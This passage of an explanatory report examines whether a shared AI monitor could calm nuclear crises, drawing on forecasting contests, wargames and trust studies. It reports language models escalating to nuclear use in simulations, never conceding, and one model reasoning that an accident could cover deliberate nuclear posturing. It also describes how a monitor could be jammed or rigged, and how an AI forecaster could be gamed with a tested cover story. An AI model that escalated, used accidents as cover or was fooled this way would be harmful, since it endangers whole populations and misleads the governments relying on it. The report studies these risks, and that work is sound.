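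Researchers have tested the networks much less than the models. *Two kinds of robustness are not the same* (2026) notes that they have paid comparatively little attention to how AI earthquake detectors perform when some of a network's channels are missing or noisy. This can happen without interference, but an enemy could also cause it deliberately at the worst moment.

A state can stop the monitor from calming a crisis by leaving it without an answer for ten minutes, even if the monitor never reports anything false. Whoever jammed the OSCE's drones cut off monitoring data without fooling any AI, and the Russian radiation stations stopped sending data in 2019. A shared monitor should therefore never report "no launch" when it has no data. Each report should list which sensors were working, which were jammed and which disagreed, so that both governments can see how much of the sky it covers.

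## Simulated crises, forecasting contests and studies of human trust

A shared monitor can report accurately and still fail if leaders misread the report or refuse to believe it. Researchers cannot experiment on leaders during a nuclear crisis, so the evidence on how leaders would respond comes mainly from forecasting contests, games in which language models play heads of state, and experiments on volunteers.

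### Forecasting an attack before the launch

A sensor can detect a missile only after launch, but a forecasting system could estimate the chance of an attack days earlier from troop movements, speeches and news reports. Even a rough estimate would help leaders decide how seriously to take an alarm.

On public questions, AI forecasters have nearly caught up with the best people. Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals', with zero as a tie:

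| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

If the two teams were equally good, luck would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points about 94 per cent of the time, so the summer result is a statistical tie. Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points, so adding models to a monitor does not remove the need to choose good ones.

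The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result from another test, which compares AI with people who have outstanding forecasting records. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that bots held five of the top ten places in late August in the summer Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. AFP reported in October that AI systems had finished first and second.

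Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, disagrees. Its *Not So Fast* says that language models have not equalled its forecasters in work for clients, though it admits that the sample is small. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, raises a different doubt. On some ForecastBench questions, forecasters receive the current price from a prediction market, which reflects what other people already expect. Of the forecasters with enough results to judge, 442 did worse than that price and none reliably beat it. A forecaster can therefore do well by staying close to the market price, but a market is unlikely to price a secret attack correctly unless somebody leaks the plan.

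Answering most contest questions is also nothing like predicting a surprise attack. Typical examples in *FutureEval Spring Results* are how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by mid-March. Alexander, in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, cites a closer example from the Metaculus Cup, "Will the US attack Iran?", but forecasters could follow that confrontation in the news. A government planning a surprise attack tries to make its behaviour look ordinary. It could also test its cover story on the same AI and revise it until the forecast stayed low.

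Contests cannot measure skill at forecasting very rare events. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of an attack on any given day at one in a million and another puts it at one in 10,000. After a year without an attack, their scores would differ by only about 0.00000001 under a common scoring rule that averages squared errors. But the difference between the forecasts matters when an alarm goes off. If the detector raises a false alarm one day in 1,000, the chance that the alarm is real is about 0.1 per cent under the first forecast and about 9 per cent under the second.

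To de-escalate, leaders need conditional forecasts, such as whether state B will recall its submarines if state A recalls its bombers. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that about a year earlier AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Specialists he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the best people. To study the problem, the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can do what is impossible in a real crisis: reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows.

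A shared forecast could also change the likelihood of the event it predicts. If the system showed both governments a 30 per cent chance that B would attack, A might prepare to strike first, and B would see the preparations.

### Language models as heads of state

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), an influential early study, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of one language model each run an imaginary country for 14 simulated days. The copies chose from 27 actions, from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. The researchers tested five models, all now long out of date, in simulations that began with peace, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five escalated in some way, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

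In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of the experiment with one small model, running ten simulations of each version. Adding fewer than 50 words that told the model to write down ways to de-escalate before it acted cut its average escalation score by 57 per cent. Making its output less random cut the score by 48 per cent. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. The result is less reassuring for rivals who share a model, because such a short instruction had such a large effect. A and B would have to bargain over the instructions as well as the threshold for an alarm.

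*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models in longer games. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 played rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Each model commanded a side 14 times. The table shows how often each model reached each level at least once in a game.

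| | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the game replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, as it occasionally did to simulate an accident. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding something, however badly it was losing. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

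Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 much more likely to use tactical nuclear weapons. It used them in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all its games with one. This is worrying for missile warning, where decisions always have a deadline. However, Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other differences between the scenarios may explain part of the effect.

The simulated accidents are the part of these games most relevant to a shared monitor. At least one happened in 86 per cent of games. Each accident changed one player's move, and only that player knew it was an accident. The opponent saw just the aggressive move. Payne gave the players no neutral source that could confirm the accident. Running the games again with such a source, reliable in some games and rigged in others, would be an easy way to test whether a shared monitor calms a crisis, at least between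 AI models. Confirming an accident might not be enough, because the players also looked for ways to exploit their own accidents. In one game, Claude reasoned that an accident could provide cover for deliberate nuclear posturing.

Payne's rates are much higher than those in a larger experiment that asked for single decisions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to questions based on 151 scenarios. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time, though they chose nuclear threats 8 to 22 per cent of the time. Part of the gap may be due to game length, since longer games give models more chances to use nuclear weapons. A model with a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use on each turn would use nuclear weapons at least once in about 28 per cent of 16-turn games, and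 Payne's games averaged roughly 16 turns. Most of the gap remains unexplained. Another difference is that only Payne's models had an opponent to beat.

### Playing a leader and reporting a fact

These results are little help in estimating how often an AI monitor would be wrong. A model playing a leader receives a goal and picks an action, and there is no correct answer to compare it with. Engineers can check a monitor's reports against known launches, because its task is to report what measurements show. A model that chooses reckless actions as a leader could still be excellent at detecting missiles.

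The distinction weakens as reports go beyond measurements. "Two missiles have left the sea" is a statement about measurements, "B is preparing a first strike" is a judgement about intentions, and "disperse the bombers" is advice. The wargames matter more as a shared model comes closer to giving advice. Rivals could avoid most of the problem by limiting the model to measurements and leaving judgements and advice to people.

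The experiments also suggest checking a monitor built on a language model by asking it the same question several times. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. For 24 per cent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A government that received a missile warning from a shared monitor could reasonably ask whether repeated runs had given the same answer.

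Engineers could also test a monitor by swapping the countries' names. In otherwise identical scenarios, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use about 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, since countries have different nuclear doctrines, and some answers for China cited its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. Doctrine would be a weaker reason for a monitor's answers to change with the country's name. If a monitor identified the same infrared recording as a missile only after engineers changed the flag on the map, neither government should trust the result.

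The language a model reasons in may also affect whether it chooses a nuclear strike. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country whose opponent could not retaliate, with 30 runs for each combination of model, scenario and language. The prompt said that the country's leaders expected to win. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of English runs and no Japanese runs. Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in 53 per cent of English runs, 13 per cent of Japanese runs and every French run. Five other models launched in most runs whatever the language.

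In another test, Touchent gave Claude Sonnet an English prompt and told it which language to reason in. The model launched 93 per cent of the time when it reasoned in English and 37 per cent when it reasoned in Japanese. If American and Chinese teams each used a shared model in their own language, they might get different advice from identical data. They should compare the model's output in both languages long before a crisis, even if they want only factual reports.

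### Mediation without fact-finding

An AI can also help people find wording they can accept. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published experiments with an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, involving more than 5,000 people in Britain. Members of small groups wrote down their opinions on divisive political questions. The AI drafted statements meant to win the whole group's support, then revised them after members criticised the drafts. The groups were less divided afterwards. Participants preferred the AI's statements to a human mediator's 56 per cent of the time, a modest advantage over mediators who were not professionals.

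In a 2023 experiment with 1,574 participants, Lisa Argyle and colleagues tested a lighter form of help. They paired people who disagreed about gun control for online conversations, and an AI suggested politer or clearer ways to phrase messages. The suggestions improved the conversations, especially for the partners of people who received them, but did not change participants' policy views on average. Such suggestions might still help two governments on a crisis line, because they need to avoid a war that day even if their dispute remains unsettled.

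Neither AI checked whether what people wrote was true. The participants disagreed about policy, and no one gained much by lying. If B has launched a missile and denies it, a statement that both governments can accept may do harm. Once both sides accept what happened, a mediator could help them agree on how to describe a report from the shared monitor, or on the order in which they stand down.

### Trusting the machine too much or too little

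Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. In the largest study of it in a security setting, published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft. Participants then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and the researchers' description of the adviser also affected how much participants relied on the advice.

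If leaders behave the same way, a short briefing on the shared monitor could be worse than none, because it might move them from distrust to overconfidence. They would need practice with the monitor's mistakes as well as its successes. But the participants were members of the public, and the advice did not come from equipment an enemy had helped build.

Real weapons crews have both accepted false computer warnings and disregarded correct computer data. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery classified a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq as a hostile missile. The crew accepted this and fired, killing both airmen. In July 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's computer had recorded the airliner climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. The correct data did not prevent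 the error because the crew, under pressure, saw the attack they expected. People in a similar position could also disregard a shared monitor that correctly reported no launch.

Researchers have put security professionals into games with AI, but mostly to study questions other than trust in a shared monitor. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national-security experts and to language models. The two groups broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario strongly affected the models' responses. Telling a model that the people it was simulating were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a November 2025 game in which defence attachés from NATO countries faced an AI playing the enemy. A more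 useful test of trust would give officers from rival countries a report from a shared monitor that contradicted their own sensors, and record which source they believed.

### Evidence from a rival

People judge the same proposal differently when it comes from an enemy. In the 1980s the psychologists Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and colleagues asked Americans about a plan for deep cuts in both superpowers' nuclear weapons. When the researchers attributed the plan to President Reagan, 90 per cent thought it was even-handed or good for the United States. The figure was 80 per cent when they attributed it to unnamed policy analysts, and 44 per cent when they attributed it to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

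The neutral analysts lost only ten points compared with the president, which is encouraging for a monitor run by a neutral operator. But the respondents were passers-by judging a proposal, not states deciding whether to trust a sensor that a rival may have rigged, where doubt can be sensible.

Suppose that, after an alarm, state A thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that state B is attacking. The shared monitor then reports no launch, as it would 99 per cent of the time if there were no attack. How much this report should reassure A depends on how likely A thinks the monitor would be to report no launch during a real attack, either because of a fault or because B had rigged it.

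| Chance that the monitor would report no launch during an attack | A's estimate of the chance of an attack after the report |
|---|---|
| 5% | About 5% |
| 20% | About 17% |
| 50% | About 34% |

A one-in-three chance of nuclear attack would not reassure anyone. Random selection of equipment, signed readings and the other safeguards give A's leaders a reason to use the first row, but only if, before the alarm, the leaders understood these safeguards or trusted the advisers who did.

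### The Harvard study group

*Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025), a report by a study group at Harvard's Belfer Center, considers how AI might affect military bargaining and crisis diplomacy. It warns that AI may misread an adversary's actions when data are incomplete or misleading, and may then recommend a response that is premature or too strong. Faster machines could also leave diplomats less time to calm a crisis. The report adds little independent support because it is a policy paper whose main experimental evidence on escalation is a Stanford wargame, apparently the one by Rivera and colleagues.

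Mishra and colleagues make eleven recommendations, none of which is a shared monitor. The closest is a set of international standards for testing military AI. They also want operators to know more about a system's limits and training data, to counter automation bias. They suggest making explainable AI part of arms-control agreements, because a country that adopted it alone might fear falling behind.

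Horowitz, who co-authored the nine-country experiment, proposed a more modest "autonomous incidents agreement" to the group, according to the Belfer Center's *AI and Geopolitics*. It would be based on Cold War agreements about ships and aircraft, and would set rules for autonomous military systems in peacetime and standard steps for calming dangerous encounters. Like the AI incident channel between Washington and Beijing, it would not require rivals to share any sensors. Horowitz thought it realistic because the great powers all want to avoid accidental conflict.

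### Stakes, secrets and unwelcome findings

In all these experiments, participants faced few or no consequences for a wrong answer. Fear might make a real leader more cautious than a player in a game, or more willing to strike before it was too late. Researchers cannot find out which by adding players or running more simulations.

Leaders also have secret intelligence. Suppose a spy tells A that B is about to attack, while the shared monitor detects nothing unusual. A can't show B the spy's report without endangering the spy, and the monitor can't assess evidence it hasn't received. Volunteers who see only an AI's advice and their own screen don't face that conflict. Exercises could include secret messages, some of them false, but the players would know that someone wrote them for the exercise.

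The hardest thing to simulate is a leader who would rather not believe the monitor. Volunteers usually have no reason to prefer a wrong answer, but a president may have promised to punish an attack, want a pretext for launching one, or fear looking weak at home.

Governments can overstate a neutral body's findings, as Washington and Beijing did in the 2026 dispute over test-ban data, or reject them outright. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the UN Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. Nine days later Vice President Dick Cheney said on television that ElBaradei was wrong, and the United States and its allies invaded that week. The inspectors were right, and although their reports did not stop the war, they gave other governments grounds for refusing to support it. A shared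 monitor that reported only to A and B would not give other governments such grounds, so there is a case for sending its findings to a few other countries.
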